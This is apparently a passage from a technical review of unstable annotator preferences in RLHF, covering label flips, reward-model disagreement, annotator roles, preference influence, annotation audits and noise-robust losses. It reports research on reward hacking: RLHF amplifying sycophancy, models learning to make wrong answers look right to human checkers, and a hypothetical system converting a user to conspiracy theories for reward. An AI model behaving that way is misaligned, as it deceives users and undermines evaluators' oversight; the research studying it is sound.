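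Part of the puzzle may be how Wu selected the pairs. The paper doesn't specify which model supplied the margins, or whether "lowest" means closest to zero or most negative. A negative margin means that the reward model scores the rejected response above the preferred one. If Wu used signed margins from the clean model, the hard swap mostly reversed labels that already conflicted with that model's scores, and should have made the data more consistent with them. If "lowest" means closest to zero, the swap reversed labels that were little better than chance. Neither reading easily explains why the signal collapsed.

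Other researchers have deliberately reversed low-margin labels and found that it helped. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made the reward model worse on the test set, and that reversing their labels improved it. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF pairs on which a model disagreed with the human label. A language model trained on the edited labels improved more over its starting point than one trained on the original labels.

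Close pairs may still matter more than the simple formula suggests. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, a reward model trained only on the strongest preferences quickly reduced its training loss to zero and learned surface patterns. Perhaps only close comparisons require a model to learn anything subtler. But the hard swap is weak support for the idea that wavering on close pairs ruins a reward model, at least until someone repeats it with a stated selection rule and with guessed labels in place of reversed ones.

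### When the reward model contradicts its labels

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF. They compared two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project that had the same training data, except that one also trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each conversation for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to the reward score with the others held constant.

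Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored a harmless text 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, and after training it scored the harmless text 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So noisy labels can teach a reward model much of what the developer intends, and can even reduce how much it rewards style.

Even after training, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher on 26% of the pairs, including 8% on which the earlier model had agreed with the annotators.

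| Before training on HH-RLHF | After | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the label | Agrees | 26% | 74% |
| Agrees | Agrees | 48% | 86% |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 18% | 34% |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 8% | 47% |

Some of the 26% mismatch is to be expected, because even a perfect model of people's preferences would fail to match the flipped labels, and a model that matched every label would have memorised the errors. Revel and colleagues call the mismatch "alignment resistance", which makes it sound like a failure of the reward model, but they also attribute part of it to noise in the dataset.

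The last column fits this. Where the reward model disagreed with the annotator both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with the annotator too. Revel and colleagues infer that the two models share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators'. The models' agreement doesn't show whether they are right about those pairs or have the same biases, so it would be risky to change human labels to match them on that basis alone. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone made the reward model disagree with the labels more often, which suggests that at least some of its disagreements come from style.

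### A small lean towards agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens if annotators lean towards answers that agree with the user. For example, when a user writes that antibiotics will cure their cold, annotators might prefer an answer that goes along with this over one that gently corrects it.

Let $q$ be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the same average over correcting ones. In the ideal case, the share of agreeing answers changes by

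$$\frac{q(1-q)(m_1-m_0)}{q\,m_1+(1-q)\,m_0}$$

In the earlier example of a small shift, annotators choose the agreeing answer 53% of the time, so agreeing answers score 0.12 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training on that reward raises a model's rate of agreeing with the user from 30% to 59%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 3%, because this kind of training reweights the answers a model already gives. A model that already gives the correct answer with high probability is therefore fairly safe from this shift.

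Gentle optimisation shifts the language model towards whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can push the model towards agreement even if corrections score higher on average. Best-of-N selection has a similar effect as N grows.

The label bias that produces such a gap is the average log-odds, across pairs, that annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Annotators can favour agreement in most pairs without producing this bias. If they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time against nine corrections out of ten, but only 5% of the time against the tenth, their strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs their weak preferences against the other nine. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, and the reward favours correction.

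Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added mistaken beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 answers per prompt that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. On those prompts, best-of-N selection produced more agreement with the mistake as N increased, while on the other prompts it produced less.

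The experiment supports the account of amplification well, but it started from finished reward models, not annotators' choices. Some reward models may have favoured a false answer because they hadn't learned which answer was true. For evidence about annotators, Shapira and colleagues cite Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

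They suggest two reasons for this. Annotators may choose the answer that feels more supportive, whatever they believe, or they may share the user's misconception. In the second case the preference is stable but rests on a factual error, as with the answer that gave an unsafe painkiller dose, so asking the annotator again would not reveal the error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this happens most when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because the belief in the prompt is then the annotator's own.

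## If preferences are partly made by asking, what should training aim at?

A developer could accept all of this evidence and carry on as before, because RLHF has produced useful assistants from noisy labels without anyone first settling what goes on in an annotator's head. Others think the labels record something other than preferences, or that preferences were the wrong training target from the start. The choice between these views determines which labels count as errors. If an annotator picks the short headache answer on Monday and the sympathetic one on Thursday, a developer needs a standard to judge both labels by before calling either a mistake.

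### A preference that holds 75% of the time

The argument for continuing to train on these preferences is that even a weak one, such as picking A in 75% of contexts, is worth learning. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is often the right approach to constructed preferences when they vary because annotators weigh legitimate considerations differently in different contexts.

But the 75% depends on the contexts as well as the annotator. Suppose someone picks A 90% of the time when the instructions ask for the more helpful answer and 60% of the time when they ask for the more caring one. An even mix of the two wordings gives 75% and a score gap of 1.10. The gap would be 2.20 with only the first wording and 0.41 with only the second. Each figure is a correct measurement, but a project with a single set of instructions yields only one of them, and the users who later receive answers won't have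 read any instructions.

With a low $\beta$, training will make the model give A almost every time, which may be what the annotator would want. If nothing in the prompt shows which context applies, always giving A matches their choice 75% of the time, while giving A three times in four matches it only 62.5% of the time. When the prompt contains a clue, such as a user who sounds frightened, a good reward model should learn to favour B.

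Ghafouri and colleagues object that the same 75% can come from someone with no view, or from someone following the wording or the order of the answers. A person with no view who labels a pair four times has a 62.5% chance of picking the same answer at least three times. More labels would correct the false impression that this person has a preference, but not the same impression created by wording or order.

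A more elaborate noise model, with parameters for each annotator and each item, might deal with this. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that absent preferences, constructed preferences and faulty measurements need different treatment, and that a single noise distribution would obscure the differences between them. The two positions may be closer than they seem, because a model with a term for wording can represent a preference that holds only under one wording, provided that the wording was varied during data collection. Most projects haven't varied it, so they can't estimate the term.

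Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency is skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. But this compares different people. Someone who scores nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 has little room to vary, and will look consistent however unsettled their opinions are. A noise model with a separate average for each annotator could account for much of the difference.

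### What the annotator's judgement is for

In many projects, including InstructGPT, annotators apply written instructions instead of reporting their own preferences. A developer may then need only reliable judgements, whatever the annotators would like to read.

It is hard to say what the judgements should be reliable about. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under the extension model, they try to answer as the system's designers would. Under the evidence model, they provide independent evidence about a fact or what a community thinks. Under the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public, much as a legislature does.

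Coyne discusses annotators who disagree with each other, but the same distinctions change what it means when one annotator reverses a label.

| Role | What the label is | What a reversal means | What could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | An attempt to answer as the designers would | At least one attempt failed, if the designers have a view | The designers' own answer |
| Evidence about a fact | Testimony | At least one label is wrong | A better source, such as a pharmacist |
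| Evidence about a community | One reading of what people think | Possibly nothing is wrong, if people in the community waver too | A larger representative sample |
| Authority | A vote | The voter changed their mind | A rule about which vote counts |

Under the extension model, unstable preferences become a problem for the designers. They can overrule any label they disagree with, but if they waver about how much sympathy to show a user with a headache, annotators have nothing stable to copy. Coyne says a developer can treat the designers' preferences as a fairly uniform target, which seems more plausible for company policy than for tact.

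Of the three models, only the authority model works comfortably with constructed preferences. A legislator's vote counts even if she formed her view during the debate. But Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no such authority. The annotators must be a random or representative sample of the public, which a few dozen screened contractors are not, and the designers probably have to agree to be bound by the group's judgments. It would also be strange to claim authority for a vote that depended on which answer was on the left.

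Whether low agreement between researchers and annotators is a problem therefore depends on which model a project follows. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF annotators 63% of the time, which would be a poor result under the extension model. Coyne finds that model in the InstructGPT project, whose researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. Coyne classes Anthropic's project under the evidence model because it let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Under that model, a disagreement with the researchers is not automatically an error, so anyone who estimates label noise from the 63% figure is assuming that the researchers were right.

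Projects often leave the annotator's role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that an annotator could interpret these words according to company policy, community standards or their own understanding. Coyne suspects that this vagueness partly explains why annotators so often disagree. It could also explain why a single annotator sometimes reverses a preference, since they might apply company policy to one comparison and personal taste to the next.

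Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities and choosing a role for each. Designers could decide on tone, people with relevant knowledge could check a medication dose, a sample of the community could judge offensiveness, and a representative body could decide how the model handles political controversy. For the headache answers, this would at least stop the warmth of answer B from hiding its dangerous dose. But Coyne acknowledges that someone would still have to decide how much warmth is worth compared with brevity. People's choices are likely to be least stable when values conflict in this way.

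### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should not be the target at all. People build their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change as people learn, reflect or adapt to what is available to them. There is therefore no special reason for a preference expressed at one moment to guide a system that will assist someone for years. A person may also prefer to harm somebody else.

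They add that RLHF labels mostly aren't preferences in the ordinary sense. When a project asks how well an answer follows instructions, the annotator gives what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. Someone can judge which of two limericks is better without wanting either. On this view, the labels are data about a standard, and a developer who treats them as some person's hidden reward function misdescribes what the training does. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the training signal is fixed when a project collects the data, while users and the world keep changing.

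Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with the norms appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't presume to know what the user values. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the user choose without pretending that one is best. It weighs the user's deeper values as well as the immediate request, and it may refuse to help harm other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward models for narrow tasks such as grocery shopping or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort, and one score can represent the result well enough.

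One of their examples shows why perfectly stable preferences wouldn't be enough. Suppose a project asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Even if they gave the same answer every week for a year, that wouldn't settle whether the model should copy other people's work, because they were only asked what they would enjoy.

Agreement on norms is probably more stable than agreement on answers, at least at the most general level. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research which found that people in many cultures organise their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and that these values persist for a long time. They also note that such values shape broad patterns of choice without uniquely determining what anyone does. Two annotators can therefore agree that an assistant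 should be benevolent and still disagree about the headache example.

Judgements about particular cases look less stable. Many people in the Swedish park survey defended the reverse of a moral position they had just endorsed, and PluriHarms annotators sometimes gave very different harm scores to similar requests, although those requests weren't always equivalent. Researchers could test this directly by asking people to choose between norms for an assistant and between answers, repeating both tasks some weeks later, and comparing how consistent the two kinds of choice are.

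Norms have another advantage that doesn't depend on people being consistent. When an annotator reverses a choice, colleagues can ask which of the two choices the norm supports, and "it was on the left" is not a reason under any norm of good assistance. If they had only the annotator's preferences, they would have no basis for arguing for either choice. However, norms don't settle many comparisons. With the dose corrected, both headache answers might satisfy every norm that people would agree on. Many of the disagreements that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined were partly about length, and few people would want a norm for how long advice about necklaces should be. For such pairs, a developer still has to find out what people like or let each user choose.

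### When the system changes what people want

In the cases so far, the annotator's preferences varied for reasons unrelated to the AI system. But a system that talks to someone for months may itself change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case by extending the standard mathematical model of an AI system that acts repeatedly to earn reward. The standard model scores every action with the same reward function, while the extended model lets the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, $\theta$. The score is $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the system's action. The system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world.

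In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and scores each showing at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. Suppose he scores doing nothing at 0 in either state, and the system acts three times.

| Who does the scoring | Do nothing three times | Show conspiracy theories three times |
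|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −300 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 0 | +300 |
| Bob at each step, as he is when the system acts | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |

Bob's earlier and later selves rank the two courses in opposite orders, and each is consistent. Better measurement can't resolve this. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has exact access to both reward functions, but that doesn't settle which one should count.

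A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him whenever it has at least three steps. Using his initial preferences protects him here, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there.

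Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either can reward influence that some version of the person would object to or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that condition.

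They compare ordinary RLHF to scoring answers by the preferences a person ends up with, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. If an answer changes the reader's preferences, the reader scores it by the new ones, which could reward flattery or a show of authority. The comparison is loose, and they acknowledge that it depends on simplifications. An annotator who spends a few minutes on two answers usually isn't the person who asked, and probably wants much the same things afterwards. The comparison fits better when a company trains on users' own ratings of long conversations.

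### Misled or changed

Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and emotions, as well as preferences, in the cognitive state $\theta$. This makes the mathematics general, but it treats someone whose values have changed the same way as someone who has come to believe something false.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case of persuasion. People checked a language model's answers under time limits. After RLHF, the checkers approved more of the wrong answers, although the model had not become better at the tasks. The checkers presumably wanted correct answers throughout, but the model had become better at making wrong answers look right. The result is therefore not evidence that RLHF changed anyone's preferences.

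One way to separate persuasion from preference change is to tell people the truth and see whether they withdraw their approval. A checker who learns that a program doesn't run should stop approving it. Someone who has come to enjoy conspiracy theories as entertainment may keep watching after learning that they are false. The test is less reliable if the system has also changed whom the person trusts, because they might reject the correction. A false belief can also change a person's attitude. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, participants explained answers they had never given, and their views were still shifted a week later.

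### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran call their proposal constructive alignment. They argue that a system in regular contact with people can't avoid influencing what they want, so developers should aim to govern that influence. Their model tracks beliefs separately from preferences:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ the person's preferences, $b$ their beliefs and $a$ the system's action. The variable $m$ covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. The model therefore includes the effect of asking, and designers are responsible for that effect.

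The system tries to improve the person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints. The last column applies each constraint to Bob.

| Constraint | Requirement | Would it protect Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't set a person's urges, goals and values against one another beyond a set tolerance | Only if conspiracy theories conflict with his other values |
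| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person doesn't regret what happened | No, because by then he approves |
| Bounded influence | Preferences shift no further or faster than a set limit, compared with a baseline | Yes, if the limit is strict |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow | Yes, if the theories are false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open | Perhaps, if it is unsure |

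Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as letting the final Bob do the scoring, because he judges from a state that the system produced. Epistemic integrity protects him best, and it can serve as a separate criterion only because Kanwal and Tran separated beliefs from preferences. It would protect the would-be poet less, since he may have no false beliefs and simply wants something that will make him unhappy.

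The formula for bounded influence can also miss large effects. It compares the person's average preferences under the system with their average under the baseline. A system that was equally likely to push someone hard to the left or hard to the right could leave that average unchanged, and would appear to have had no influence.

Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch. They leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how much change to allow, and what the baseline should be. They suggest that the baseline for a teaching assistant might be a human tutor, since a tutor who changed nothing about a student would be a poor one. They also say the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool that people use briefly may need simpler ones.

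The system would also have to infer people's preferences from their behaviour and feedback, so it would face the same problem of unstable answers. With a flip rate of 20%, someone whose preferences never change will give a different answer on 32% of repeats. If months of using an assistant reversed one preference in ten, that figure would rise only to about 36%. Even with a comparison group who didn't use the assistant, researchers would need roughly 2,700 repeated comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

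## How can a project detect unstable preferences and limit the damage?

To measure how stable its annotators' choices are, a project has to show them a few pairs a second time. Collecting one label each on more pairs can't measure this. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators label 2,000 items each at \$0.50 a label, for a total of \$5,000. Showing each annotator 5% of their items again adds 500 labels and costs \$250.

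A project can test whether preferences are stable by showing annotators some items twice. One proposal is to put at least 20 other items between the two showings, and to use a separate session if possible, so that annotators don't answer from memory. The most thorough version of this proposal repeats 20–30% of items after a week or two and adds interviews with 10 to 20 annotators. It raises the labeling cost by at least 50%.

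### What 500 repeats can measure

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice on 68% of repeats. If a project found the same rate with 500 repeats, the 95% interval would be 64% to 72%. Assuming every pair is equally likely to flip, that corresponds to a flip rate between 17% and 24%. With only the 75 repeats in that study, the range for the flip rate is 13% to 31%.

The 500 repeats give a much less precise estimate for each annotator than for the whole group. With five annotators there are 100 repeats each, but with 40, as in the InstructGPT project, there are only 12 or 13. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per person, but even 20 is a small sample. If a project dropped everyone who matched their earlier choice on ten or fewer of 20 repeats, it would drop about 7% of the people whose true match rate is 68% and keep 41% of the people who guess every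 time. If it instead used 100 repeats and dropped everyone who matched on fewer than 60, it would misjudge less than 5% of each group.

A match rate may also be low because the answers in each pair are nearly equal. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret agreement near 50% as a sign that the annotator has no real preferences, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same rate for anyone comparing such answers. The audit should therefore include some pairs in which one answer is obviously better. An annotator who reverses their choice on those pairs probably isn't reading the answers.

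### Swapped sides, new wordings and second opinions

If annotators pick the left-hand answer without thinking on 10% of pairs, and the project randomises the sides, the left-hand answer will win about 55% of the time. Chance would rarely move that share by more than one percentage point over 10,000 labels, so the habit would be obvious even if no pair were repeated. It would also show up in 2,000 labels from a single annotator, where the margin of error is about two points.

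Swapping the sides in half of the repeats is a weaker test of the same habit. The swap would lower the match rate in that half by at most 10 points, and with 250 repeats in each half, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of 8 points. Swapped repeats are more useful for detecting habits that cancel out in the totals, such as favouring the left on some prompts and the right on others.

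To test whether wording affects the labels, the project can write two versions of the question and randomly assign one to each comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues consider "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" equivalent, but wouldn't add "and complete" to a question about accuracy, because that introduces a second criterion. Each pair still needs only one label, so the test adds almost nothing to the cost of labeling. The project can check whether, say, longer answers win more often under one wording, though it can't tell how a particular pair would have been labeled under the other. With 1,000 labels split between the wordings, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points. With all 10,000 labels split this way, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points.

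Rewording the prompts themselves takes more work. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate two to four hours of skilled labour for 1,000 pairs of equivalent prompts, or 7 to 14 seconds per pair. This seems far too optimistic given how hard it was to find equivalent prompts in PluriHarms.

Finally, a second annotator can label the 500 repeated pairs for another \$250, which lets the project estimate persistent disagreement by the subtraction described earlier. The margin of error is about 6 points, which is small enough to tell whether annotators disagree because they have different stable preferences or because each annotator's own choices vary, but too large to measure a subtle mixture of the two.

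| Check | Extra labels | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 500 pairs after a delay | 500 | Choices that vary between occasions | Errors people make every time |
| Randomise the sides, and swap them in half the repeats | None | Habits of picking one side | Influences within the answers, such as length |
| Assign two wordings at random | None | Choices that depend on the wording | Anything that affects both wordings equally |
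| Have a second person label the repeated pairs | 500 | Persistent differences between people | Biases they share, and why they differ |

The whole audit adds 10% to the cost of the labels. None of the checks would reveal that five annotators all prefer padded answers, or show whether persistent disagreement comes from people interpreting "helpful" differently.

An audit is more useful early in a project. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks and the first weeks are for calibration. If a team repeats pairs from the first batch in the second, it can check whether annotators' choices are stable while there is still time to rewrite the instructions for the remaining four batches.

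### Removing inconsistent annotators

The obvious response to a bad audit is to drop the annotators who did worst. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half also rated prompts more harshly, by 13.2 points. They take both results to show that ordinary averaging gives unstable, permissive judgements too much weight.

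The PluriHarms filter sorts prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm. It measures the variance of each person's scores within a theme and divides it by the variance expected in a random set of that person's scores. But nobody rated a prompt twice, so the filter doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Someone who thinks one privacy question is harmless and another is dangerous will look inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores next week.

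People who score near the top of the scale can also look consistent just because their scores have little room to differ. Dividing the variance within a theme by the overall variance corrects for this in the simplest case, where someone scores everything between 95 and 100, because both variances are small. The problem remains for people who use both ends of the scale.

Two annotators can agree on the order of ten prompts and still get different inconsistency ratios. Suppose the lenient one scores five prompts on a dangerous theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five on a mild theme 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The strict one gives each prompt double the lenient one's score, up to the limit of 100. All five dangerous prompts then get 100, so the strict annotator's ratio on that theme is zero, against about 0.2 for the lenient one. The strict annotator's ratio is higher on the mild theme, but averaged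 over both themes it is only half the lenient annotator's. A filter based on this ratio would drop the lenient annotator before the strict one, although we have assumed nothing about which of them is more stable.

The limit at zero can have the opposite effect, making lenient people look consistent on mild themes, so the overall result depends on the mix of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's inconsistency correlated negatively with their average harm rating (−0.65), which could come partly from the scale's limits. Repeating prompts would test consistency more fairly, especially if the researchers compared people with similar average scores.

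A good part of this effect may also come from using only half the annotators, whichever half it is. The researchers simulated verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking the majority. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Removing a random half would show how much of the change comes from the smaller pool. A changed verdict also isn't necessarily a corrected one. If a project wants to know what a community finds harmful, dropping the inconsistent annotators would exclude the community's more permissive members.

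Dropping annotators may also target the wrong source of variation. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between harm themes account for about half of the unexplained variation in the inconsistency ratio, while differences between annotators account for only about a tenth. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits predict almost none of the variation in the ratio. This is a reason to check the prompts before blaming the annotators, although a theme can also have a high ratio because its prompts really differ in harm.

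No test yet shows that filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open empirical question. They also suggest giving inconsistent annotators less weight instead of removing them, which discards fewer labels but relies on the same measure. Removing an annotator who fails on obvious pairs is much easier to defend than removing one whose scores vary on contested pairs.

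### Ties and degrees of preference

An annotator with no preference produces a misleading label only if the interface requires a choice. Lambert's example of the most common way to collect preferences is a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The simplest way to train on such data is to discard the ties, but this loses the information that the two answers are about equally good.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, keep the ties by adding a margin $\alpha$ to the Bradley-Terry model. Answer A wins only if its momentary appeal exceeds B's by more than $\alpha$, so

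$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \alpha)$$

and a tie takes whatever probability remains after a win for A and a win for B. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, two answers with equal scores tie 24% of the time, and each wins 38%. At a gap of 1, A wins 62% of the time, B 18%, and they tie 20%. Training on a recorded tie pulls the two scores together and stops once they are equal. An ordinary model that treats one of the tied answers as the winner keeps pushing them apart.

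Guo and colleagues trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 20,000 pairs, of which 0% to 30% were ties. They report that their method consistently predicted preferences better than direct preference optimisation. However, the ties were pairs to which GPT-4 had given equal quality scores, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when annotators can say they have no preference. The method also did better on data without ties, so part of the gain must come from the margin itself.

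Annotators can still use a tie button to give two different answers, "these are equally good" and "I can't tell", and only the first is a judgement worth learning from. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a separate "unsure" or "cannot judge" option that annotators can use without penalty. If a project pays annotators for decisive answers, they will give them even when they have no preference.

The strength of an annotator's preference may help a developer decide which labels to trust. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, strong preferences had an estimated flip rate of about 15%, and slight ones about 29%. A label's information is proportional to $(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate, so a strong label would carry nearly three times as much information as a slight one, though these estimates rest on only 75 repeats.

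Most projects reduce such grades to a binary choice before training, and there is little evidence that keeping them improves reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes training with a related kind of grade, which labels each answer good, normal or bad. Adding these grades changed the average score on four reward-model benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size. Without RewardBench, which has known contamination problems, the average rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points. These grades describe the quality of each answer, not how strongly someone prefers one to the other, and the test didn't examine whether annotators would give the same grades again.

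### Keeping only the clear preferences

A stricter option is to train only on choices that annotators felt strongly about. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does this, keeping 291 of 821 judgements and discarding 148 ties and 382 slight preferences.

If the flip rates above are right, the slight preferences contained about a third of the information in all the non-tied labels. Each one carried little information, but there were more of them. Losing them may matter more than that fraction suggests, because a reward model has to learn about tact or relevance, rather than obvious faults, from close pairs. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, a model trained only on the strongest preferences picked up surface patterns.

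Testing only on clear pairs also makes a model look more accurate than it is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports accuracy only for strong preferences, so a developer can't tell how the model would do on most comparisons, where people had a slight preference or none. A safer plan is to keep the slight preferences with a lower weight and report accuracy for strong and slight ones separately.

### Clearer criteria and slower choices

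Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad words such as "helpful" with specific questions about accuracy, completeness or clarity, each with examples. When a project needs an overall verdict, they suggest stating the priorities, such as accuracy before fluency. Annotators comparing the headache answers would then know whether an unsafe dose outweighs a sympathetic opening.

There seems to be no direct evidence that such criteria make people repeat their choices more often, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Annotators in the study by Qiu and colleagues judged how similar two answers were more consistently than people usually choose between answers, which suggests that descriptive questions help. But the participants whom Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained to judge by the score so far became more predictable, although their choices matched that rule only about half the time. A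 detailed rubric can stabilise the labels by replacing the annotator's preference with the developer's.

The case for asking people to deliberate is no stronger. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators reread some part of the text in 54% of comparisons, and that rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other. Switching back and forth between the two answers, which happened in about 18% of comparisons, was more common among those who disagreed.

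Neither result shows what would happen if a project told people to reread, since hard pairs probably cause both indecision and disagreement. Rereading also doesn't always mean weighing the options again. Annotators returned to the answer they went on to choose in 38% of comparisons, and to the one they rejected in 25%. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the end of each answer, because people tend to skip the end. That might prevent some mistakes, but nobody has tested it.

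An experiment could assign some annotators to wait or reread before choosing, then have annotators compare the same pairs again weeks later. Researchers should be cautious about asking for written reasons, since the altered surveys of Strandberg and colleagues suggest that justifying an answer can itself lead people to settle on a view.

Lambert also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers, a question he credits to John Schulman. Using someone else might reduce the bias towards answers that agree with the prompt's author, but it would make long conversations impractical, because the second person would have to choose an answer before the first could reply.

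### Correcting for random flips

A project can change the training loss to compensate for labels that are wrong at random if it knows how many there are. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this for direct preference optimisation, and the same correction works for a reward model.

Let $L(w,l)$ be the ordinary loss for a label that records $w$ as the winner and $l$ as the loser, and let $e$ be the flip rate. We want a corrected loss $f$ that, averaged over possible flips, equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. If $w$ is the true winner, the project records this correctly with probability $1-e$ and reverses it with probability $e$, so we need

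$$(1-e)\,f(w,l) + e\,f(l,w) = L(w,l)$$

The same must hold when $l$ is the true winner:

$$(1-e)\,f(l,w) + e\,f(w,l) = L(l,w)$$

Multiply the first equation by $1-e$ and the second by $e$, then subtract. The terms in $f(l,w)$ cancel, and the remaining factor $(1-e)^2 - e^2$ equals $1-2e$. This gives

$$f(w,l) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

Suppose the flip rate $e$ is 20% and the model scores the true winner 1 point higher. The ordinary loss on a correct label is 0.31. The corrected loss is −0.02 when the recorded label is right and 1.65 when it is wrong. Since 80% of labels are right, the average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31 again. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased if $e$ is known and the same for every pair.

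In the earlier example, where flipping 20% of the labels cut A's share from 90% to 74%, the corrected loss restores the fitted gap from 1.05 to 2.20. Conservative DPO, an older method, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other, which would shrink the gap further, to 0.59. That makes the model more cautious but doesn't correct for the flips.

The correction can't recover the information that the flips destroyed. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of the trained policy is at most proportional to

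$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of labels, under simplifying assumptions about the policy. At a flip rate of 20% this bound is 1.7 times as large as with clean labels.

The corrected loss can also lead to overfitting. It equals the ordinary loss minus $e/(1-2e)$ times the score gap in favour of the recorded winner. If each pair appears only once in the data, a flexible model can lower this loss without limit by memorising the labels and widening the gaps. Opposing labels on similar pairs would prevent this, as would a limit on the scores.

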